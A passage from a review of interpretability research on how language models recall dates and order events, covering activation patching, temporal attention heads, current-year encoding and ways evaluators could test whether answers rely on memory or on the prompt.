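Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, reached a partly different conclusion about Llama-3-8B. They scrambled the tokens of the name or the year, then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. In layers 4 to 8, the name's activation was almost the same whatever the year, and they conclude that the model identifies the subject without regard to date and applies the date later. The two accounts may be compatible, since Niwa and colleagues' patches had their largest effect in the middle layers, which come after layer 8. The name's activations could also be nearly identical overall but still differ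 by year in the few directions that affect the answer.

### What nobody has traced

The birth-year study examined a comparison, while the studies of temporal heads and routes examined the recall of a single fact. Ordering two events requires both recall and comparison. To answer "Did Ronaldo join Juventus before Messi left Barcelona?", a model has to recall the date of each event (2018 and 2021) and then compare the dates. Park, Niwa and their colleagues studied recall in the opposite direction, from a date to a fact. Nobody seems to have traced the whole process of answering such a question inside a model.

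A model can hold the same information in separate ways, so the mechanisms found so far may not simply combine. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the current one, both by asking directly and by checking whether they continue "In 2024 there" with "was" or "is". Telling a model that it was a different year changed its direct answer for 94.6% of the years tested, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses for only 1.7%. The direct answers and the verb tenses also depended on different internal mechanisms.

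*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a similar split between what a model reports and what it reasons with. The prompt gave a colour and a rule for sorting colours between two people. In Qwen2.5-3B, altering one set of directions changed the colour the model reported but not the person it chose, and altering another set did the reverse. A similar split for dates would be another reason not to rely on the dating check alone.

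For questions with dates in the prompt, the closest research is on comparing numbers. When the prompt contradicts memory, as in the altered passages about Messi, researchers have studied attention heads, but apparently not for questions about the order of events. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which doesn't cover questions about time, describes earlier research that found some heads favouring the memorized answer and others the answer in the prompt. Later work found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so an evaluator can't measure reliance on memory by checking only which heads are active.

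Researchers have studied reasoning models even less. One of the four models that Niwa and colleagues tested was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but they had it complete a sentence without reasoning first. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that some attention heads that had hardly mattered became essential after models were trained to reason about mathematics, so results from an ordinary model may not apply to its reasoning version.

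Written reasoning can also improve recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts that they have stored but can't produce when asked directly. So a model that orders events better after reasoning may simply recall the dates better, with no change in how it compares them.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's activations can separate prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for recall, and asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Even a stable direction would be of limited use for telling how a model answers questions about time. "Was Ronaldo born before Messi?" calls for both recall and reasoning, and a sign that the model has recognised a type of question doesn't show how it answered.

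### What these measurements can add to accuracy

If a passage gives the true dates of the fall of the Berlin Wall and Mandela's release, a correct answer about which came first doesn't show whether the model used the dates in the passage, recalled them from memory, or had memorized the order.

An evaluator can change a date in the passage by editing the text, but changing a recalled date without changing the prompt requires altering the activations. If shifting the recalled year of the Wall's fall from 1989 to 1991 makes the model answer "Mandela", and shifting it to 1985 doesn't change the answer, the model used a recalled date. Attention blocking can also test whether the model uses the passage. If the answer becomes much less likely when the evaluator blocks attention from the question to the dates in the passage, the model was using those dates. Unlike editing a date, blocking attention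 doesn't introduce a false statement that might make the model change its method.

These tests can also measure how much each route contributes when a model uses both. Niwa and colleagues did this for answers that were all correct, and the same approach could estimate how much a correct answer about order depends on the passage and how much on memory.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have memorized the order, or the evaluator may have altered the wrong layer or direction. The model may also have a backup mechanism, since Park and colleagues found that additional heads play a part in some questions about changing facts.

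The methods also take a lot of computation. Niwa and colleagues used small models partly because their tests took about 150 times as much computation per question as an ordinary answer. For the strongest closed models, only the developers have the access these tests require.
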